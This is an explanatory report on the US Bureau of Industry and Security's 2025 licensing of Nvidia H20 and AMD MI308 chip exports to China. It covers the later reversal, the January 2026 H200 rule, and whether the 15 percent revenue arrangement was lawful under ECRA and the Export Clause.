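# The Bureau of Industry and Security under Jeffrey Kessler and the 2025 reversal on Nvidia H20 exports to China

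## What was the H20, and why did it need an export license from April 2025?

The H20 is an artificial intelligence chip that Nvidia designed for customers in China, with its computing power reduced to stay under US export limits. Nvidia could sell it there without a license until April 2025. That month the US government began to require an export license (government permission to ship a controlled item to a given destination or buyer) for the H20 and for the MI308, a chip AMD made for the same market. In July the government promised to grant the licenses, and in August it issued some while saying that it expected 15 percent of the revenue.

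The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles these licenses. It also writes and enforces US export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An Under Secretary of Commerce heads the bureau, and Jeffrey Kessler took that post on March 13, 2025.

Kessler is a trade lawyer who joined WilmerHale in 2011 and returned to the firm in 2021 (WilmerHale, 2025). In between, he spent two years in the first Trump administration as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Enforcement and Compliance, a job that dealt with unfair imports and trade agreements. On February 3, 2025, President Trump nominated him to run BIS (AIP, *Jeffrey Kessler*). At his hearing, he promised to "fully utilize the tools that Congress has given BIS" and to avoid burdening American companies with overly complex rules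 (Kessler, *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*, 2025). The Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 45, with one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, voting with the Republicans (Congressional Record, *Vote on Kessler Nomination*, 2025). Besides export controls, his duties include Section 232 investigations, which can lead to import duties on national security grounds (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler*). He had held the post for less than four weeks when the H20 notice went out.

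### How the October 2023 rule measured a chip

BIS first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after it learned that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Those 2023 limits are the ones that matter for the H20. (The worldwide AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May, plays no part in its case.)

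The 2023 rule uses two numbers. Total processing performance is the regulatory measure of computing power:

*total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation*

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already include the doubling, so in practice an exporter multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

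The other number, performance density, is total processing performance divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. BIS added this measure because buyers could otherwise get around the controls by ordering many small chips that together would equal a restricted one.

A data-center chip falls under the rule if it meets any of these conditions:

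- total processing performance of 4,800 or more
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more
- total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

BIS would review applications to export chips that met either of the top two conditions to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant showed good reason. Chips that met only one of the bottom two could go to China under a license exception if the exporter notified BIS beforehand and the government did not object within 25 days.

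The H20 meets none of the four. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. The H20 is a cut-down H100, the Nvidia data-center chip that the US bars from China, and a specification table by a Wikipedia editor, SHJX, in *User:SHJX/sandbox*, puts the H100's die at 814 square millimeters. So:

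- 148 × 16 = 2,368
- 296 × 8 = 2,368
- 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The die area comes from a weak source, but the density calculated from that area matches the figure of 2.9 in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

The H20's computing power is 32 points, a little over 1 percent, below the 2,400 threshold. At 2,400, the permitted density drops from 3.2 to 1.6, and the H20 would have failed. The chip also stays under the density limit because it keeps its full-size die even though much of its computing capacity is missing. The same computing power on a die of 740 square millimeters or less would have had a density of at least 3.2.

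On November 9, 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two related chips, and that the company was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. AMD did something similar with the MI308, which Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* describes as designed with export compliance in mind.

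### What the rule left unmeasured

Neither number measures how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory (memory bandwidth) or exchange data with other chips (interconnect bandwidth). Interconnect bandwidth matters when many chips work on one job. BIS used it as a test in 2022 and removed the test in 2023, as the National Law Review explained in its summary of the new rule. Nvidia's earlier chip for China, the A800, had a link of 400 gigabytes per second. With the test gone, Nvidia could give the H20 a link of 900 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*.

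| Measure | H20 | H100 | Tested in the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 | yes |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | yes |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.4 to 3.6 | no |
| Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | no |

The H100 is 6.68 times faster than the H20 at raw computing, by TweakTown's figures, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth. It exceeds both the 3.6 terabytes per second that Guru3D lists for the H100, which looks a little high for the standard server version, and the usual figure of 3.35.

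That advantage matters most in inference, when a trained model answers users. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each one. The arithmetic units often have to wait for this data, so a chip with less computing power but faster memory can answer faster. Patel and colleagues reported that one of the new China chips was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, and they named the H20 in their headline. The H20 remained well behind the H100 for training new models.

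### From the January request to the April notice

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a review of the export control system. Days later the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that rivaled leading American ones. On January 29 the chairman of the House China committee, Republican John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to National Security Advisor Michael Waltz (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They asked the White House to consider controlling the H20 and chips of similar sophistication, and to crack down on chips designed for inference as well as training. They wrote that DeepSeek had made extensive use of the H20, though in the next paragraph they wrote the same of the H800, an older Nvidia chip for China.

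Press reports that same day described early talks within the administration about restricting the H20, according to The Diplomat's *The US Flip-flop Over H20 Chip Restrictions*. In February, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Josh Hawley jointly called for export controls on the chip too. Chinese companies evidently expected them, as they bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to a report from The Information cited in Feng and Allyn's (2025) NPR article, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*.

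Feng and Allyn reported for NPR on April 9 that the White House had put the planned restriction on hold, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan. The two said the restriction had been in preparation for months and was ready to be issued that week. The change came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost a million dollars a head. It was unclear whether Huang spoke to Trump there. One of the two sources linked the change to Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centers. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to NPR, and Nvidia declined to comment. A third unnamed person blamed part of the earlier delay on a staff shortage at BIS, which had lost a group of senior officials in February.

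On April 9, the day of NPR's report, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on April 15 in its *Form 8-K* (2025), which also said that the government had told the company on April 14 that the requirement would stay in effect "for the indefinite future". The Diplomat noted that the administration dismissed the April 9 report as "fake news". There may have been a pause that ended within days, or NPR's sources may have been behind events; the public accounts do not show which. Nvidia had also announced on April 14 that it planned to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States over four years. If the company hoped that this investment would bring relief, it had not done so yet.

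According to Nvidia, the notice required a license for the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". This was a marked change from the 2023 tests, because Nvidia could no longer avoid the requirement by reducing computing power further. The requirement applied to exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to the other countries in the US regulations' group D:5 (those under a US arms embargo), and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them. The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China, or divert them to one.

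Late on April 15, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed new license requirements for the H20, the MI308 and their equivalents, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters). AMD (2025) told investors the same day that the requirement covered its MI308, and that the company would apply for licenses with no assurance of getting them.

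### The letter and the regulation behind it

BIS imposed the license requirement without publishing a rule. It used a quicker method, an is-informed letter, which tells a company directly that a product now needs a license. Section 744.23 of BIS's export regulations, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, contains the relevant procedure. Under paragraph (b), BIS may notify a company that an export needs a license because there is an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" certain end uses, including supercomputers in China. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration may give the notice or direct someone else to give it. If the notice is oral, a signed letter must follow within two working days.

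Nvidia did not cite a regulation in its filing, so the link to section 744.23 is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Nvidia's summary of the government's reason (chips "used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China") nearly repeats the wording of paragraph (b). On April 15, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged BIS in *The H20 Problem* to block H20 shipments immediately under the same section. The institute also alleged that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of the existing supercomputer controls.

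The notice fits paragraph (b) awkwardly, because the paragraph refers to exports "to a certain end-user", while the notice, as Nvidia described it, covered every customer in China and a list of other countries. The government was treating the risk of diversion as common to all of these customers.

The same section sets a presumption of denial for applications to export to China, with some exceptions. For example, applications get case-by-case review when a foreign-made product performs the same function and does not need a US license. Nellis and Freifeld wrote at the time that it was unclear how many licenses, if any, the government might grant.

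### What it cost Nvidia and AMD

*Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025) reports that analysts had estimated H20 shipments to China at $12 billion in 2024. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for China, so it could not easily sell its inventory elsewhere.

On April 15, Nvidia forecast charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The charge it reported on May 28 was $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). Both figures cover chips and parts it had made or committed to buy, not lost sales. In the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the license requirement took hold, about a tenth of its total revenue of $44.1 billion, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It expected to lose roughly $8 billion more in H20 revenue in the following quarter.

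The Information's $16 billion figure makes sense as the value of H20s that Chinese companies ordered. They cannot have received that many between January and March, because Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion worth in roughly the same months. Nvidia's completed sales, its blocked sales and the sales it expected to lose the next quarter add up to about $15 billion, close to The Information's figure.

AMD had less at stake. In April it forecast charges of up to about $800 million, and AMD (2025) reported charges of about that amount in its second-quarter results. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, separately estimated that AMD would lose $1.5 billion in revenue in 2025, according to BusinessWorld.

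## How was the decision reversed, and what did BIS do?

On July 14, 2025, three months after the license requirement began, Nvidia announced that it was preparing to sell the H20 in China again. The Commerce Department had not yet decided on Nvidia's license applications, but the company wrote, "The U.S. government has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) reports that AMD received similar assurances from the Commerce Department.

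The April license requirement stayed in force, although headlines described the ban as lifted. Neither company could ship these chips to a Chinese customer without permission from BIS, and the only change was that the government was now willing to give it.

Earlier in 2025, BIS had begun to require licenses for sales of chip-design software to China. It dropped that requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia and AMD, by contrast, still had to apply for licenses.

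### The trade talks and Huang's meeting with Trump

American officials attributed the change to trade negotiations with China, held in Geneva in May and in London in June. After the London talks, the United States announced that it would lift certain export controls and that China would ease its restrictions on some rare earths in return. On July 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg TV that the H20 control was "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, also called the decision part of the overall trade negotiation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kessler's superior, told a reporter that the administration had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets". The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) quoted his remark in a letter of protest to him on July 27.

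In June, Bessent had denied to Congress that the deal with Beijing was a quid pro quo, according to Export Compliance Daily. When lawmakers asked whether the administration planned to ease controls on advanced chips, he said it had "done just the opposite" and cited the H20 restriction. But by his July account, the H20 was already a bargaining tool when he testified. Officials may instead have begun to describe the control as leverage only after they had decided to relax it.

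Nvidia had meanwhile been lobbying Trump and other policymakers. Jensen Huang met with them in Washington a few days before the July 14 announcement, and Nvidia said he reaffirmed its support for the administration's effort to create jobs and bring manufacturing to the United States. He also met government and industry officials in Beijing. According to the letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, The New York Times reported that Trump had made up his mind by the end of his hourlong meeting with Huang.

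The two explanations are compatible. Trade talks could have made H20 sales a possible concession, and Huang could have persuaded Trump to make it that week. But if the Times was right, Trump made the decision in a meeting with Huang, whose company makes the chip, and any review by the departments that handle export controls would have come before the meeting or after the decision. The Democrats inferred that Trump had not consulted his Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, which is plausible but not proven by the length of the meeting.

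### The weeks without licenses

The promised licenses did not arrive quickly. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on August 27, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that in late July, at least a week after the promise, the government began reviewing applications for H20 sales to China.

Part of the delay may have come from wider problems at BIS rather than the H20 itself. Reuters reported that thousands of applications from American companies were stalled at BIS and that turmoil had left the bureau nearly paralyzed, according to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*. Unnamed sources told Reuters that BIS had delayed new rules, communicated less with industry, and lost staff through buyouts and resignations. They also said that it had not yet issued any H20 licenses, with billions of dollars in orders at risk. The staffing trouble had begun before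 Kessler took office.

Huang met Trump again on Wednesday, August 6, two sources told Reuters, whose report appears in Profit's *US clears Nvidia to resume H20 chip exports to China*. On Friday, August 8, a US official told Reuters that the Commerce Department had started issuing H20 licenses. A BIS spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the bureau had issued the first ones, according to heise online's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China*. South China Morning Post's *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China* noted that it was unclear how many licenses had been issued, which customers they covered or how much Nvidia could ship. BIS also approved AMD's MI308 for sale in China that month.

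According to press reports that DW summarized, Huang agreed at the August meeting to give the government a share of the revenue, which became the 15 percent arrangement. BIS issued the first H20 licenses two days after the meeting, while thousands of other applications were waiting. The timing suggests that the White House set the pace for these licenses, but it is the only evidence.

### What is known of Kessler's part

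Trump, Bessent and Lutnick all had visible roles in the reversal. Kessler ran the bureau that issued the licenses, but nobody has publicly documented whether he recommended the change, opposed it, or learned of it after Trump had decided. The April notice does not show what he thought of the H20 either, because an official below him sends such notices under the regulation that BIS most likely used.

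Kessler's testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on June 12, 2025, a month before the reversal, is the closest thing to a statement of his views. The hearing was about the president's request for $303 million for BIS in the 2026 fiscal year, which Kessler said would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents, among other things, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

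Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the full committee, asked Kessler whether he had approved any controls to give the administration leverage in trade talks. Kessler said he had not, and that BIS imposed controls on the basis of "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests". Meeks and his colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi later wrote that Lutnick's and Bessent's remarks contradicted this sworn testimony. The statements are in tension, but Kessler was speaking about why BIS imposes controls, and Bessent about how negotiators used one of them. The government could have restricted the H20 for security reasons in April and later given up the restriction in negotiations. Kessler's answer also did not cover his grounds for relaxing a control.

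At the same hearing, Kessler estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce just 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, most of them for customers in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also said China was catching up quickly. A month later, Bessent justified H20 sales partly by saying that Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip. Both could be right, since Kessler was talking about quantity and Bessent about quality, but Kessler's estimate gave no obvious support to the case for selling.

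A year later Kessler returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee with another budget request. In his prepared statement of July 14, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he did not mention the H20 or the H200, its successor in the dispute. He complained that licenses "were being rubber-stamped" before the Trump administration, and asked for 370 more positions in enforcement. He asked for 38 more in Export Administration, which handles licensing, mainly for engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement cases, and did not mention the backlog.

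### Few H20s reached China

The August licenses produced very little business for Nvidia. By August 27, some Chinese customers had received licenses over the previous few weeks, but Nvidia had not shipped them any chips. Nvidia told investors that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October if "geopolitical issues" eased, but it included none of that in its forecast. In November the company described that quarter's H20 sales as "insignificant," and its finance chief gave no figure in her written commentary. Nvidia's February 2026 annual report put H20 revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million, a little over 1 percent of the company's H20 sales in the quarter when the license requirement began.

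Between late April and late July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of its H20 stock to a customer outside China that needed no license. That is more than ten times what it earned from sales under the licenses.

By August, the Chinese government had also become an obstacle to Nvidia's sales. After the approvals, it raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the conditions of a 2020 antitrust review. Those conditions also require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors, which is hard to reconcile with an American license requirement. The research service suggested that Beijing might be using its security concerns about the H20 to press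 Nvidia for technical disclosures and more advanced chips.

AMD reported about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025. This was more than six times what Nvidia earned from its H20 licenses, but small next to Nvidia's sales in China before April. AMD also reversed about $360 million of the charges it had taken on unsold MI308 stock, which reduced its net charge for the year to about $440 million. AMD may have been able to sell a chip of the same class under the same American policy because the Chinese measures described above were all aimed at Nvidia.

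### The January 2026 rule

BIS carried out the H20 reversal by relaxing how it handled individual license applications, without issuing a regulation, but it did put its new policy for more powerful chips in writing.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow shipments of Nvidia's H200 and similar products to approved customers in China. BIS followed on January 13, 2026, with a rule described in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China, provided that the applicant meets certain conditions. Exporters still need a license for each of these sales.

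Under the rule, a chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth. The H200 falls well below the new limits, with a total processing performance of about 15,800, the same as the H100. Nine months after restricting the H20, BIS was ready to consider sales of a much stronger chip.

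An applicant has to demonstrate three things:

- The exports will not reduce the global chip production capacity available to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer has adopted export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- An independent third party has tested the product in the United States to verify its performance and security.

The testing condition also subjects the chips to a 25 percent tariff, because they must enter the United States to be tested. Applicants who cannot meet the conditions still face a presumption of denial.

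Unlike in the H20 case, Kessler is on record supporting H200 sales to China. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," he said in the bureau's announcement. He argued that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

### Approvals and deliveries

BIS granted Nvidia its first H200 license in February 2026. The license covered what Nvidia called "small amounts" for specific customers, and Nvidia did not know whether China would let the chips in. More licenses followed, but by the end of the quarter on April 26, Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 program and had not shipped any Hopper data-center chips to China. The Hopper generation includes the H20 and the H200.

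The scale of the approvals became public only in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish license information that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called it the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history. According to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 license applications, as of May 11, 2026. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked for.

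These figures cover the H200 and the MI325X, not the H20 or the MI308. They count approvals, not deliveries, and Nvidia's H200 revenue was still zero fifteen days before the cutoff. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Defense Department has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31 percent of the total.

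At the July 2026 budget hearing, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that H200s had begun to reach China. According to Legis1, a service that covers Congress, he told the committee that companies had shipped only a very small quantity, although BIS had approved roughly $10 billion in licenses. Sales then picked up, and in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was forty times its entire revenue from the H20 licenses.

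### The reported pressure on staff, and Nvidia's halt

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said that in some cases he had told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary for The Next Web, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

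All three sources are anonymous, and the committee's records are of limited use in checking their claims because the records end in May, while "recent months" in a November article probably mostly means the period since then. An approval over another department's objection would not be improper in itself. Commerce can overrule the departments of State, Defense and Energy on a license, and they can appeal, ultimately to the president. The report concerns the H200, so it does not fill the gap in what is known about Kessler and the H20.

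BIS issued a statement on November 20, the day after Mast published the records. A spokesperson said that the Commerce Department had a long record of transparency with Congress about H200 licensing, "including both approvals and rejections", and that the January rule imposed significant additional security requirements on applicants. The passages ABC News carried do not address the alleged pressure on staff. Nvidia's spokesperson said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year, with strict conditions and limited volumes, which does not sound rushed. That could be true of the program as a whole even if Kessler hurried particular applications.

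On November 17, Kress, now the interim chief executive, told investors the company was no longer sending licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had also left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. The American approvals remained in place, and Nvidia's spokesperson said shipments had stopped despite them.

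One likely reason is that the Chinese government was holding back import approvals. Earlier in November, The Next Web had reported that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong as a result, according to Stanciuc. If so, some of the $2.4 billion worth of chips Nvidia had sold may never have reached the mainland.

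## Was the 15 percent arrangement lawful, and was it paid?

Nvidia's general counsel testified in December 2026 that the company had not paid the 15 percent. AMD said it was ready to pay, but it is unclear whether it did. No statute or regulation provided for the payment. The Export Control Reform Act bans license fees, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports, though the constitutional ban may not apply to chips that never pass through the United States.

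### The August announcement

On August 10, 2025, two days after news of the first H20 licenses, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China as a condition of getting export licenses. Trump confirmed the figure the next day. He told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20 percent in return for approving the sales, and that Huang had talked him down to 15. On August 12, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics.

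Nvidia was more guarded. Kress, its finance chief, told investors on August 27 that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent, but that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025). The company's filing, which Capital Brief quoted, used nearly the same words. Nvidia also warned that any request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

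A regulation would have specified what counted as revenue and when and whom the companies had to pay. But BIS could not have made the payment lawful just by issuing one, because a regulation cannot override a statute or the Constitution.

### ECRA's bar on fees

Section 1756(c) of ECRA provides that "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The case against the 15 percent arrangement takes only a few steps:

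1. Nvidia and AMD needed licenses under regulations that BIS issues under ECRA, and they applied for them.
2. While the applications were pending, the president asked for a share of the revenue, by his own account in return for approval.
3. A payment in return for approval is a fee charged in connection with the consideration of an application.

The government could reply that the ban covers only the cost of applying, whereas the arrangement charges for sales, since a company that applied and then sold nothing would owe nothing. This reading is possible, but it would make the ban nearly useless, because BIS could not charge $100 to process an application but could charge $100 million to approve it. The phrase "in connection with" is also broad enough to cover a payment that the government negotiates while it decides on an application.

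A better reply for the government is that the licenses never depended on the money, since BIS issued them and Nvidia shipped some chips without paying. Trump's own description of the bargain and the Financial Times report are evidence against this.

### The Constitution's ban on export taxes

Article I of the Constitution says, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this Export Clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance premiums as applied to policies covering goods on their way abroad, even though the tax did not single out exports.

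The government may still charge exporters for a service, so the dispute would depend on whether the 15 percent was a tax or a fee. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Supreme Court allowed a 25-cent charge for a stamp on each package of tobacco meant for export. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and its price did not depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), a unanimous Court struck down a harbor charge on exports, set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. The government called it a user fee, but the Court treated it as a tax because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbor.

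The 15 percent arrangement looks much more like the harbor charge. BIS does about the same work to license a $10 million shipment as a $1 billion one, but the payment would be 100 times as large for the second. The rate is also 120 times the one the Court rejected in 1998.

Calling the payment a fee helps against the constitutional objection only if the amount matches the cost of a service, which it does not, and it invites the objection under ECRA. Calling it a tax avoids the word "fee" but conflicts with the Export Clause. It also raises the question of who imposed the tax, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

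### Was the payment voluntary, and were the chips American exports?

If Nvidia and AMD freely agreed to pay, the government might argue that it had not taxed or charged them. It could add that because it was entitled to refuse the licenses, it was also entitled to grant them on condition of payment.

The trouble with the first argument is that neither company could sell its chip in China without the government's permission. The second would greatly weaken the Export Clause, because the government could require a license for a product and then sell the license. Courts have also limited the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a permit. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court applied such limits to demands for money from a landowner who wanted to build. That case concerned property rights and land use, so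 it would support a challenge to the 15 percent arrangement but would not decide it.

The government has a stronger argument about geography. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and the Export Clause bars taxes on articles exported "from any State". If an H20 traveled from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, it is hard to say that anyone exported it from a state. American export controls still apply to such a chip because they cover American technology abroad, but the constitutional ban may not apply.

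This argument could defeat the constitutional objection for many of the chips. But it doesn't avoid ECRA's ban on fees, which applies to the license application regardless of where the goods ship from. The government would also still need a law authorizing it to collect the money.

### Why a court test was unlikely

Nvidia and AMD were the obvious plaintiffs. Either could have paid and sued for a refund, as U.S. Shoe did, but both needed more licenses from the same government. ECRA also exempts BIS licensing from the ordinary law on judicial review of agency decisions, so a company that lost its licenses in retaliation would have had few ways to challenge the loss.

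Most other people who objected could not have sued. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and being a taxpayer is rarely enough. This rule also limits members of Congress. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six lawmakers could not sue over a statute that they said had weakened their votes. A shareholder might have sued a company's directors for paying an unlawful charge, but only if the company had paid it. A Chinese customer could have complained of higher prices only if a chipmaker had passed on the cost.

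### Nvidia's lawyer testifies

On December 2, 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions behind closed doors from the leaders of two House committees. He was under oath, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), released with the 183-page transcript five days later.

*Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Teter as saying that the administration had expressed "an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay 15 percent of its H20 revenue. He said he "pointed out we're not going to do that" because there was no regulation or statute behind it, and he cited both ECRA's ban on fees and the Constitution. On the few chips Nvidia had shipped, he said, "we didn't pay any 15 percent."

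Teter seems to have told the administration this, although he does not name his listener in the quoted words. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the objection as a warning to the company, according to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, in the newsletter The Intellectualist (2026). Teter may have told both. Either way, his testimony is hard to reconcile with August 2025 reports that Nvidia had agreed to pay. Huang may have accepted the figure in conversation with Trump before the company's lawyers ruled out paying it, or Nvidia may never have committed to paying.

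Nvidia's licensed H20 sales came to about $60 million, so 15 percent was only about $9 million. The company could therefore decline to pay without costing the government much. Had it sold the $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s it once thought possible in a single quarter, the government would have expected $300 million to $750 million, and a refusal would have been harder to overlook.

Meeks drew a harsher conclusion from the testimony. "They were trying to do something illegal," he said of the administration in a television interview quoted in *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026). Teter's account supports the claim that the administration asked for money without legal authority but, as Gooding also noted, does not show that the government collected any.

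### AMD said it would pay

By contrast, AMD chief executive Lisa Su said at an event in San Francisco in early December 2025 that the company had licenses for some MI308 chips and was ready to pay the 15 percent if it shipped them, according to investingLive (2025). Jon Peddie Research also covered her remarks and noted that legal scholars saw a possible conflict with the ban on export taxes.

AMD did ship MI308 chips in the last quarter of 2025. Su later said the orders dated from earlier in the year and had been waiting for a license, according to Sun (2026). The company expected another $100 million in MI308 sales in the first quarter of 2026.

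At 15 percent, AMD would have owed about $58.5 million on its $390 million of sales in the last quarter of 2025, and $15 million for the next quarter if its forecast was right. This is several times what Nvidia would have owed on its H20s. Su's promise makes payment plausible, but it is not evidence that AMD paid. The lack of a regulation and the ban on fees also applied to AMD, so its lawyers had the same grounds for refusing as Nvidia's.

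### From a share of revenue to a tariff

For the H200, the administration wanted 25 percent and turned to a tariff to collect it. On January 14, 2026, the day after BIS published its H200 rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent Section 232 tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains that the president's power to impose these national security tariffs comes from the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

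A tariff on imports can raise money from sales to China only if the chips come to the United States first. Exporters would otherwise have no commercial reason to send chips made in Taiwan through the United States, but the January rule requires testing there. The chip enters the country, the importer pays the tariff, a laboratory tests it, and the exporter ships it to China under a BIS license.

According to The Intellectualist, Meeks said the administration devised this route after Teter objected to a direct payment. The order of events fits his account but does not prove that the objection prompted the change.

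The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 15 percent arrangement. It rests on a statute, Section 232, and the importer pays it on goods entering the country, not for an application to BIS. The Supreme Court has also read that section broadly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), it allowed President Ford to use it to charge license fees on imported oil.

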